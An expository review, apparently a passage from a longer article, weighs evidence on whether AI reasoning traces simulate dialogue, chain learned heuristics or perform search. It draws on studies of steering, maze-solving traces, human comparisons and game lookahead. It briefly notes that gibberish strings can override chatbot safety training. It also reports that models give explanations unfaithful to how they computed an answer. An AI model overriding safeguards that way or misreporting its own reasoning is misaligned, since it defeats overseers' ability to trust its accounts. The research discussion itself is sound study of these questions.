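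The definitions also overlap with those of search. Kim and colleagues count moving to a different approach as a perspective shift, and giving up on one path to try another as backtracking. One of their examples of conflict is "Wait, that can't be right", but a lone solver checking a sum would write the same words. A model that had only learned to search in prose would therefore also score high on conversational behaviour. The counts show that reasoning training makes traces more conversational, but not whether the conversation helps the model reach its answers.

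### Steering a model towards surprise

Kim and colleagues intervened in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of the model's middle layers and looked for features active mostly in conversations and near the start of a sentence. They selected feature 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!" when one speaker reacts to another. About 66% of its activity occurs in conversational text, which puts it in the top 1% of features.

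They then added the feature's direction d to the layer's activations h at every token:

h′ = h + s × d

The strength s determines how far the activations move towards conversational surprise, or away from it if s is negative. On 1,024 Countdown problems, accuracy was 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at s = +10 and 23.8% at s = −10. At s = +15 and s = −15, the steering disrupted the model and accuracy was lower.

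Kim and colleagues also steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems, to check whether almost any change to the activations would help. Feature 30939 helped much more than the average feature of either kind. The random conversational features beat the non-conversational ones by only about 4 percentage points, so most of the 28-point gain comes from something more specific than conversation in general.

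Steering may raise accuracy by making the model check more. At s = +10, the traces contained on average 5.8 more instances of verification than without steering, while the largest increase in any conversational behaviour was 2.2, for questions and answers. In Countdown, verification means comparing a result with the target, so a model that tries more expressions will also verify more often. On this reading, "Oh!" triggers another attempt, and the steered model solves more problems because it tries more combinations. The accuracies are also raw percentages, so they include the effect of any change in trace length.

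Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a statistical model that splits the gain into a part due to changes in verification, backtracking and similar behaviours and a part that is not. The first part was 0.066 and the second 0.228, so these behaviours would account for a little over a fifth of the gain. The model relies on counts of the behaviours, so if Gemini missed some of the checking, or if the steering made each check more careful without making checks more frequent, the second part would include some of the effect of checking.

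Steering also activated a wider range of features that a language model had labelled as related to personality or expertise. These labels are so broad that nearly half of all 32,768 features count as expertise, and the personality features include one for informal expressions of confusion or frustration. Even a single solver who says "hmm" and "oh" more often would activate more of them.

The experiment shows that a direction associated with conversational surprise can double the accuracy of one small model on one arithmetic game. It is weaker evidence about R1, because the 8B model learned its style of reasoning by copying R1's traces. "Oh!" may have become a cue for checking in the 8B model because R1's checks often begin that way.

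### Rewarding answers and rehearsing dialogue

Reinforcement learning can test whether a model starts to reason in conversation without being trained on example traces. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown for 250 steps. The reward was 90% for correct answers and 10% for correct format, with nothing for conversation itself. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and answers and conflicts of perspective became more frequent throughout training. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them to find an answer. By step 120 the model was writing "we" and remarks such as "Again no luck".

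Reconciliation, which means combining conflicting views, hardly increased. That makes sense for Countdown, where a proposed expression either equals the target or does not, so there is nothing to combine. The small increase also makes the traces look less like a group reaching agreement and more like a series of rejected attempts.

Kim and colleagues also trained models on one of two sets of examples before reinforcement learning. A larger model wrote 600 dialogues between two, three or four characters and 600 monologues, all with correct solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of problems, and the one trained on monologues solved 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. A Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one. Initial training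 on Countdown dialogues also sped up later training on a different task, telling true political headlines from false ones, although there the comparison was with models that had no initial training.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure made the difference, since the problems and answers were the same. But in the examples they print, only the dialogue includes a failed attempt and a recovery. One character reaches 20 when the target is 32, and another says "Wait, let me recalculate", while the monologue goes straight to (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. In Stream of Search, training on mistakes and recoveries also beat training on clean solutions, even though the text contained no speakers. Comparing the dialogue with a monologue in which one person makes and corrects the same mistake would show how much the second speaker adds.

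### Comparing traces with human reasoning

If the model imitates a thinker, its reasoning should resemble human reasoning in ways that training did not reward. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, tested people and models on a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased button.

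The game separates two abilities. Sampling is choosing which button to press, and inference is drawing the right conclusion from the colours seen. Bayes' rule gives the ideal inference. Each button starts with a probability of 1/4 of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability for A becomes

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375.

If button A then shows green, the probability that A is the biased button falls to about 0.11, because the biased button rarely shows green. Guiomar and colleagues measured inference by comparing a player's final choice with the ideal choice from the same evidence. They measured sampling by comparing the evidence the player gathered with what a near-optimal program would have gathered.

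The study compared 4,600 games from 46 people with more than 55,000 from language models. People named the right button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Longer reasoning greatly improved the models' inference, and some models did better than people at it. Longer reasoning improved their sampling only slightly, and the best quarter of human players still sampled much better than the models.

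To describe how players used the evidence, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a simple model of memory:

memory now = (1 − β) × memory before + new evidence

A player with β = 0 weighs all the evidence equally. A positive β means the player gives early evidence less weight, and a negative β means the player gives it more. With little reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a negative β. In one game, it continued to favour button C after the evidence had begun to favour A. With more reasoning, its β was close to zero and it switched to A. With longer reasoning, the models generally weighed evidence more like skilled human players.

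Guiomar and colleagues describe this as alignment with human cognition, but it is weak evidence that the models imitate people. Competence explains the results better. Skilled players are close to the ideal, so any model that gets better at inference will also get closer to them. In sampling, where people and models differ most, longer reasoning did little to make the models more like people. And models that other researchers had trained directly on records of human choices, without long traces, resembled the human players less than reasoning models did.

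*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares the content of human and model reasoning. It defines 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification, backtracking and awareness of one's own abilities, and uses GPT-4.1 to find them in 192,212 model traces. For a direct comparison, it uses 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving 30 everyday problems, and 450 traces from 15 models on the same problems.

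Every element in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' traces, as the simulation view would predict. But after allowing for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces, with step-by-step ordering 67% more common. People referred more often to their own situation and abilities. In a problem about a friend who answers messages late, a participant spoke of "my friend" and of feeling hurt, while the model Olmo-3-7B analysed "the situation the user described". If Olmo imitated a person here, it imitated an adviser rather than the person with the problem.

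People and models differed most when their reasoning failed. People's correct solutions scored 1.81 out of 2 for logical coherence and their incorrect ones scored 1.02, a gap of 0.79. The gap in the models' traces was only 0.18. People who failed also tended to say they were bad at this kind of problem. The models' failed traces were still fluent and coherent, but they contained 71% less verification of individual steps than the successful ones.

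A trace that faithfully imitated a struggling person would become muddled when the person did. The models' traces read more like the work of someone who writes well whether or not the argument holds. Part of the difference may arise because people speaking aloud ramble and leave out familiar steps, whereas models learned mostly from written text. It would be fairer to compare the traces with people's handwritten working.

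The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports on an earlier version of the study, which had only 54 human transcripts. In one example, a person solved a checkerboard puzzle with a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, much of it listing coordinates, before it reached an abstract argument. People rarely have the patience to write that much, so in this case the length of the model's trace comes more from training than from the people it learned from.

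### How a simulated thinker should fail

A model that imitates a thinker should reproduce the thinker's weaknesses, including biases that a reward for correct answers has not removed. It should also give up where a person would, even with plenty of room to continue. Shu and colleagues saw something like this when they put several questions into one prompt. QwQ-32B solved 74% of questions from the AIME mathematics competition when given one at a time, 48% when given five at once and 27% when given ten. The traces for ten questions were only about 3% longer than those for one, although the model had room for far more. In one trace for a set of five mathematics questions, the model worked at length on the second, wrote "No, I think I have to give up here" and then guessed at the third.

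When the model gives up with words of resignation, it may be imitating a tired student. But if it rarely wrote longer traces in training, it might also have learned to stop at around a certain length, and words of resignation are a fitting way to end. Asking the model to answer the same ten questions in the voice of a tireless expert would help separate these explanations. If the imitated character determines when the model gives up, it should then continue for longer.

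One weakness of a simulated discussion is that its speakers share one network and read the same text. Suppose three independent people are each right 70% of the time. A majority vote among them is right about 78% of the time. If all three repeat one judgement, the vote is right only 70% of the time, yet their agreement looks just as convincing. If the trace simulates people deliberating, a false claim early in it should therefore sometimes persuade every later voice, including the one that sounds sceptical. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that successful models avoid it through disagreement, but they did not plant false claims in the traces to see how often the voices object.

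The model may also voice doubt only because a thinker would do so at that point. Such doubt would follow correct steps as readily as wrong ones and leave the answer unchanged. The frequency of doubt does not reliably show whether it is imitated in this way. *Cognitive Foundations* found that on everyday problems, models backtracked more in correct traces than in incorrect ones, whereas the study of underthinking found more changes of approach in wrong answers than in right ones. A better test would insert either a real error or a correct but odd-looking step at the same point in a trace and sample many continuations from each version. "Wait" should follow both steps about equally often if the model is only imitating doubt, but should be more common after the error if the model is checking its work.

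## The case that the trace is a chain of learned heuristics

On the heuristics view, the whole trace consists of learned responses to context. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as an if-then rule or a table lookup. For example, if "Wait" often came before a correct answer in a certain kind of context during training, the model may have learned to write it in similar contexts. It could then write "Wait" without checking anything or imitating anyone.

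The view has two versions, which differ about whether the words in the trace matter.

### Retrieval and policy

In the retrieval version, the trace is a prompt that the model writes for itself. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who specialises in automated planning, describes his working hypothesis in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. He suggests that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He compares the trace to mumbling words to jog your memory. Related words may help, but the exact words hardly matter as long as you remember something useful.

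Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the idea as an inequality. For a task T, there may be some additional text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

On this account, training teaches the model to produce a suitable A for each task. The inequality doesn't require A to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that strings of gibberish can override chatbots' safety training, so text with no ordinary meaning can strongly affect a model's behavior. In the invented trace for the 24 game, "fractions are allowed" would help because it makes the context resemble worked solutions that contain fractions.

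In the policy version, the model has learned when to break a problem into parts, when to check a result and when to change its approach. Each of these rules is a reflex that links cues in the context to a type of next step:

next step = π(cues in the context)

On this view, π is the whole set of learned rules. One such rule would be to write "wait" after two failures in the 24 game. The words in the trace matter because each step supplies cues for later ones.

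Outcome-based reinforcement learning could easily produce such reflexes, since it reinforces checks that tend to precede correct answers even if the model doesn't represent why checking helps. The LessWrong post quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had said four years earlier that systems trained by reinforcement learning look like "a grab bag of heuristics" associated with high reward. He expected these heuristics to become more general as systems improved, but not to separate into a goal, a model of the world and a search. He was discussing reinforcement learning in general, so his remark is at most a prediction about reasoning models.

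The two versions make different predictions about a trace whose content is unrelated to the problem. Such a trace could still help if its role is to prompt the model, but it should be useless or harmful if the model relies on it for cues about what to do next.

### What a heuristic looks like inside a network

The clearest examples of learned heuristics come from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama3-8B and three other language models, none of which is a reasoning model, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one forward pass.

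To find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on one prompt and replaced a single component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how much the probabilities of the two answers shifted. In Llama3-8B, a few attention operations copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then build up the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

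Most of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can recognise. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more probable as answers. Others respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even. Such rules can combine to produce an exact answer that no single neuron computes. Suppose one neuron raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another does so for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three, so it receives the most support.

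Nikankin and colleagues tested whether these neurons cause the answers by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. Switching off the neurons for several patterns that a prompt fit lowered accuracy much more than switching off an equal number of neurons that did not match the prompt.

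The model seems to make errors when its rules are weak or do not fire as they should, rather than because it lacks rules for certain numbers. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more neurons matched the prompts it got wrong, but together they gave slightly less support to the right number. If rules were missing, fewer neurons should have matched those prompts. The errors also seem to have little to do with how hard the sum would be for a person.

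Nikankin and colleagues defined the categories themselves, and they counted a neuron as an example of a rule if its activity overlapped enough with what the rule predicted. They also note that people's methods for arithmetic depend on splitting numbers into digits. Models that read one digit at a time might have learned something closer to those methods.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is also not a reasoning model. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other looks up the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1.

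Both studies examine single forward passes, so they support the heuristics view only at the level of circuitry. To extend it to the trace, researchers need evidence about how one step leads to the next.

### Training on traces from other problems

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, provide some of that evidence by training small transformers from scratch on traces that a program can check line by line. The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells still to examine and gives each cell n a score:

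f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h(n) is the distance from it to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, adds its neighbours to the list and stops when it takes the goal. Each operation becomes one line of the trace. A checking program replays the model's trace and rejects it if any operation is illegal or if the resulting path differs from the model's answer.

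Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 500,000 mazes with correct solutions. They gave some models no traces, some the correct A* traces, and some swapped traces, in which each maze came with the trace of another maze. A swapped trace has the right format but contains no information about how to solve the maze it is paired with.

The training mazes were of two kinds, Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and Searchformer mazes, which have randomly placed walls and may contain loops. The tests also included Kruskal and depth-first mazes, which have no loops, and Drunkard mazes, which may have them. The table gives the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

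| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

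Models trained on Wilson mazes did much better with traces than without them, but it made little difference whether the traces belonged to the right maze. Among models trained on Searchformer mazes, the one trained with swapped traces did better on every test than the one trained with correct traces, although none of the traces it generated was valid. Valmeekam and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the Searchformer training with different starting weights or a different shuffle of the traces.

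They also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces, and rose again as the share approached 100%. They infer that a trace helps because it follows a consistent pattern, whether or not the trace is correct.

This partly supports the retrieval version, since text without relevant content improved the answers. But a swapped trace contains nothing about the particular maze, so it cannot help the model retrieve a solution suited to that maze. It can only provide a familiar context and additional forward passes in which to compute. The additional passes could help without any retrieval, and researchers at New York University have found that rows of dots can sometimes replace a readable trace.

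The result shows that a model can learn to benefit from a trace with irrelevant content when its training provides nothing better. A model that learned from relevant traces may still use their content, so the result doesn't rule out the policy version for ordinary reasoning models.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

The models trained on correct traces mostly followed A*. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the Wilson-trained model's correct answers came after a valid trace. The Searchformer-trained model's figure was 81.1% on the kind of maze it was trained on, so nearly one in five of its correct answers followed a trace with an error.

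Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes of the same length, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct answers had a valid trace. On longer mazes, which needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct answers had a valid trace. They conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm without its underlying mechanism.

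The fall in validity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single wrong operation makes the whole trace invalid. At five tokens per operation, a trace of 4,250 tokens contains 850 operations. If the model makes one random error in every 1,300 operations, the probability of a valid trace is

(1 − 1/1,300)⁸⁵⁰ ≈ 0.52.

A model could therefore carry out A* almost perfectly and still produce valid traces only about half the time. The drop in accuracy is harder to reconcile with the model having learned A*, since the algorithm works the same way on longer problems. But transformers often struggle with texts longer than those in their training data, whatever procedure they have learned.

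In about 8% of the Wilson-trained model's responses across the five tests, the trace follows all the rules of A* but the model then gives a path that doesn't match it. These cases are more telling because the model cannot have simply taken its answer from the trace.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning improved the answers without reliably improving the traces. In the model trained on Searchformer mazes with correct traces, it raised accuracy on those mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on Wilson mazes, this share stayed around 98% on those mazes. So rewarding answers does not necessarily make traces less valid, but it does little to prevent this.

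### Trace length and difficulty

If a model works through a problem step by step, harder problems should require longer traces. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this with a model trained on correct A* traces for Wilson mazes. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations A* needs to solve it.

In the first test, the model only had to walk from the start to the goal on 100 grids without obstacles. It solved 5 of them. On some of the easiest, it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid path.

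On Wilson mazes, by contrast, Valmeekam and colleagues report that ranking the problems by trace length gave almost the same order as ranking them by difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical order). On Searchformer mazes the correlation was 0.02, so trace length was practically unrelated to difficulty. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires.

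The Searchformer result doesn't fully support this conclusion. The model solved none of those mazes, so its traces on them show how long it continues after its procedure has failed. Even a conventional search program with a faulty rule for generating moves could run for a long time on an easy problem. When the model's procedure worked, the length of its traces did increase with difficulty, as it would in a search.

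The empty grids are a greater problem for the search view. A general search procedure that can solve a maze can also solve an empty grid. The model's procedure apparently depended on features of the training mazes, where walls leave few ways to continue from most cells. An empty grid offers several from almost every cell, so the cues the model had learned were missing.

Reasoning models write longer traces for harder competition problems, but these problems also tend to be less like the training data, so the extra length could reflect difficulty or unfamiliarity. To separate the two, researchers need problems that are simple but unfamiliar, like the empty grids, or long but routine.

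### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that terms such as "reasoning trace" and "thinking" encourage readers to believe that the text explains how the model reached its answer. They accept that the trace improves performance and may sometimes be meaningful. But they think any meaning may be a coincidence that arises because the training data contained people's explanations.

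Guo and colleagues reported an "aha moment" in DeepSeek's model. When a person says "aha", it marks a change in their state of mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no such internal state, and that its next forward pass differs from the previous one only because the context contains one more token.

The lack of a separate memory doesn't settle whether a model detects anything before it writes "aha". The forward pass that produces the word takes the whole trace as input and could first detect a mistake or a new connection. Similarly, in the whiteboard image, a person with no memory of earlier intervals can still notice an error on the board and write "wrong". Whether a model does this depends on what happens in its activations.

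The position paper also reports experiments by members of the group, who trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions that divide into smaller, checkable ones. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps with correct final answers did better than those trained on correct steps. In a study with human readers, traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training another model, but people rated them lowest for interpretability.

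Another study by members of the group found that showing people a trace, or a summary of one, made them more likely to accept the model's answer even when it was wrong. This is a good reason to check answers independently, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommend. But it does not favour the heuristics view, because a persuasive trace could mislead readers however the model produced it.

DeepSeek's training method spreads the reward for an answer evenly over the tokens in the output, and the group's analysis finds that this encourages longer outputs. If so, part of the growth in R1-Zero's traces during training may be a by-product of the method rather than a sign that the model learned to think for longer.

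Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that analyses of "societies of thought" are often qualitative and fail to connect the story in the trace to the final answer. This is a fair objection to counts of conversational behaviour, but it is less convincing against the steering experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which strengthening a single feature associated with surprise doubled a model's accuracy on an arithmetic game.

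### From small models to large ones

The maze models have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they were not trained on ordinary language. These results may not apply to a large model, because pretraining on human writing may keep its use of words closer to their usual meanings. Valmeekam and colleagues accept this limitation because they can check the maze models' traces, while they consider the long, ambiguous traces of a model like R1 nearly impossible to verify.

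They also ran a preliminary test with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained further on 50,000 Wilson mazes, this time with the A* traces written in English sentences. Without traces, the model solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes and 78.2% of depth-first mazes. With correct traces, it solved 100% and 99.3%, and every correct answer on both kinds came after a valid trace. With swapped traces, it solved 98.0% and 76.6%.

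Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with those for the small models, since the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original Qwen model, which solved about 1%. But the right comparison is with the model trained without traces, and swapped traces lowered accuracy relative to that model on four of the five kinds of maze. They also did worse than correct traces on all five. The content of the trace therefore mattered for the pretrained model, by nearly 23 percentage points on depth-first mazes. This is the study's only direct test of the objection, and the result supports it.

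The evidence for learned heuristics may not hold for newer and larger models. A well-known study by Apple researchers reported that models' accuracy collapsed on certain puzzles, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the study had found only a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this problem, and added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. His claim still needs a published test.

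Quanta Magazine also reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026. The model cannot have retrieved the complete solution, because nobody had written one. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement, and describes such models as "stitching together" a plausible result from patterns they have absorbed. But the model must still select the pieces and check whether they fit. The retrieval version can't explain how it does that without adding either the learned rules of the policy version or some form of search.

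### When chained heuristics become an algorithm

A large enough collection of heuristics could carry out a search, just as a computer can run any algorithm even though each of its logic gates follows a trivial rule. The LessWrong post acknowledges that almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited, which makes some versions of its hypothesis impossible to refute. It also acknowledges that a language model may search or plan through a process built from heuristics. It adds that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so published results probably exaggerate how common the rules are.

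To compete with the search view, the heuristics view has to rule something out, such as the model having a procedure that works regardless of how familiar the input is. The school method of addition is such a procedure. It has a short description that covers numbers of any length, and it works as well for rare numbers as for common ones. A set of learned rules works only where training has provided suitable rules and ways to combine them.

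In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common on the internet, and a shift of 1 is the simplest. A model that relies on memorised patterns should therefore do best at 13, and one that moves letters step by step with occasional slips should do best at 1. In 2024, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested this on GPT-4 with written intermediate steps and found both effects. Accuracy peaked at 13, but it was also higher for shifts that required fewer steps.

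The second effect, a decline in performance as the number of steps grows, still doesn't show whether the model is using an unreliable algorithm or a limited chain of heuristics. A model that used a heuristic to move a letter one place forward, and could repeat it only a limited number of times before failing, would also do worse on longer shifts.

Another option is to specify what determines the next step. In the policy version, two contexts with the same cues should lead to the same kind of step, even if different options remain untried. Suppose two traces for the 24 game end with the same two failed attempts, but the model has already tried every promising fraction in the first trace and none in the second. If the model is responding to the recent failures, it should suggest fractions about equally often in both, whereas if it is searching and keeping track of its options, it should suggest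 them much less often in the first.

Researchers would have to specify the cues before running this test. If they could add "the set of untried options" to them afterwards, the policy version would fit any result and no longer differ from search.

### What should go wrong

On the heuristics view, errors should depend more on how unfamiliar a problem is than on how many steps it requires. The empty grids are the clearest example so far, because the model failed on nearly all of them while solving about 80% of mazes that require far more computation. Such evidence is more persuasive when the unfamiliar problem is also easier, because a search would then need less computation.

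Irrelevant wording should also affect the result, because a cue can trigger a step where it isn't appropriate. In the 24 game, the order of the four numbers doesn't change the possible solutions, so a systematic search with enough tokens to finish should succeed equally often with 3, 3, 8, 8 and with 8, 3, 8, 3. A model that responds to familiar patterns may recognise a useful pair of numbers only when they appear next to each other. People also overlook things because of how a problem is presented, so a simulated thinker might make the same mistake. This prediction therefore mainly separates heuristics from search.

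Finally, some invalid traces should end in correct answers. This follows most directly from the retrieval version, in which the trace only has to help the model retrieve the right answer. In the policy version, an invalid step is more likely to lead to a wrong answer, because later steps depend on it. But a search can also reach the right answer despite some errors. If a model following A* adds a wall cell to its list and never uses it, the trace is invalid but the path may still be correct. An error is strong evidence against search only if it should have changed the answer and didn't.

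## Whether written lookahead and backtracking work as a search algorithm does

A reasoning trace can contain every visible part of a search without being one, because the written steps may have no influence on the answer. Two properties of real search make this testable. A search program changes its choice at the root based on what it finds deep in the tree, and when it backtracks, it restores an earlier state exactly as it was before the failed attempt.

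### Two moves and their replies

Suppose a player has to choose between moves A and B. Judged by the position right after the move, A looks worth 5 and B looks worth 3. The opponent has two replies to A, which leave positions worth 1 and 4 to the player. Every reply to B leaves a position worth 3. A competent opponent will pick the reply that leaves 1, so A is really worth 1. The minimax rule expresses this:

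value of a move = lowest value among the positions after the opponent's replies

A minimax player therefore picks B, while a myopic player, who judges only the position right after the move, picks A. Both players could write the same trace, including the reply that leaves only 1, but the reply affects only the minimax player's choice.

Backtracking needs a different test. When a chess program finishes evaluating move A and starts on move B, it returns to a stored copy of the position and keeps only the lower value it gave A. A reasoning model can't do this literally because it can only add tokens, so the failed attempt stays in its context. At best, it can use the conclusion from the failed attempt and ignore the rest.

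### Lookahead in four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, applied the first test to the board game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Models have probably seen far less of this game than of chess in training, so they are less likely to play it from memory.

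Full traces were available for 14 of the 27 models in a tournament, giving 9,696 traces from 1,092 games. Another language model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a tree of the moves explicitly considered in it, with the model's candidate moves at the first level, the opponent's replies at the second, and so on. Chen and colleagues checked 140 of these trees against trees a person had drawn from the same traces. Three quarters matched exactly, and most of the others differed only slightly. GPT-5 did not systematically miss the deeper moves.

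The trees were shallow, with the deepest line in a trace averaging 1.78 plies across models (a ply is one move by one player). Earlier research estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, with experts looking further than beginners. The comparison is approximate because researchers inferred the human figure by fitting a model of planning to people's moves, while the figure for language models counts only what they wrote.

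Models that wrote larger trees won more games. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, with the same weights. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that search effort helps, although the higher setting may also have made the model read the board more carefully. When they separated the effects of breadth and depth, the number of candidate moves predicted a model's win rate, but the depth of the lookahead did not. This analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth, because it covered so few models and breadth and depth were correlated.

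### Which value decides the move

The next step was to predict each model's move from its own tree. Chen and colleagues gave every position a score h, based on how many unobstructed lines of two, three or four pieces each side had and how close the pieces were to the centre. They then compared several ways of turning these scores into a choice. The full-tree version applies minimax to everything the model wrote. The myopic version scores only the position after each candidate move. A discount version lies between them:

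value = (1 − γ) × h + γ × minimax value of the deeper positions

If γ is 0, the player is myopic, and if γ is 1, the player uses the whole tree. In the example above, A is worth 5 − 4γ and B is always worth 3, so the player switches from A to B only if γ is greater than 0.5.

The myopic version predicted moves better than the full-tree version for all 13 models with enough usable trees. When only one version was right, it was the myopic version in 1,236 turns and the full-tree version in 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. But in the same kind of analysis of people's moves, the tree-search version had predicted better.

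The result partly depends on the scoring. With a more general set of features, γ was still zero for 10 models, but it was 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 0.21 and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at its high and medium settings. Some models may therefore give deeper positions a little weight. But even with a γ of 0.44, the player would value move A at 3.24 and still make the wrong choice.

A myopic player in this sense can still take account of the opponent's threats, because the score counts them in the position after the move. The player can recognize that the opponent has three in a row without writing down the reply that completes the line. The models that gave the opponent's threats more weight relative to their own threats won more often.

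The written trees are also incomplete. The 140 human-annotated traces contain 800 candidate moves but only 186 opponent replies, so most candidates have no reply. The full-tree version takes the lowest value among the replies the model wrote and compares it with candidates that the model never followed up. A sensible player would distrust this comparison. The fits are good evidence that the models do not run minimax on their written trees, but weaker evidence that the lookahead has no influence at all.

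### Deleting the lookahead

Chen and colleagues therefore edited the traces of three models. They deleted selected paragraphs, closed the trace and had the model choose a move without further reasoning. Deleting only the closing paragraphs, in which the model confirms its decision, changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. In the other edits, they deleted these paragraphs and the ones listed in the table below, which also gives the percentage of turns in which the move changed.

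| Also deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the model's own first move | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Everything about the rejected move with the longest analysis | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
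| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the model's own first move | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The trace matters, since the models often changed their move when they could no longer read the analysis that supported it. But restoring only the paragraphs about the move brought back nearly all the original choices, and also restoring the paragraphs about replies to it made almost no difference.

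Deleting a rejected move entirely is a weak test, because a minimax player would also keep its choice if a worse option disappeared. The last row of the table shows a more informative test, equivalent to leaving "A looks worth 5" on the page and erasing the reply that reduces its value to 1. A minimax player would then switch to A, but these models almost never switched. We would expect this if the replies had never affected their choices, although in many games the rejected move may not have looked attractive even without the reply.

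However, the experiment doesn't rule out that lookahead determined the move indirectly. The edit keeps a paragraph such as "this move is too weak" because it mentions only the candidate, even if the model reached that verdict by considering the opponent's replies. Later forward passes can then use the verdict without the analysis behind it. To rule this out, researchers could change one of the opponent's replies in the middle of the trace and let the model write a new verdict before it chooses a move.

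### Why a model might ignore what it wrote

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, which may all be partly right. Attention may be bad at passing values back up a tree when the relevant positions are scattered over a long text. The models may also have learned a rule other than minimax, such as responding to the most obvious threat, which would fit the view that they apply learned heuristics.

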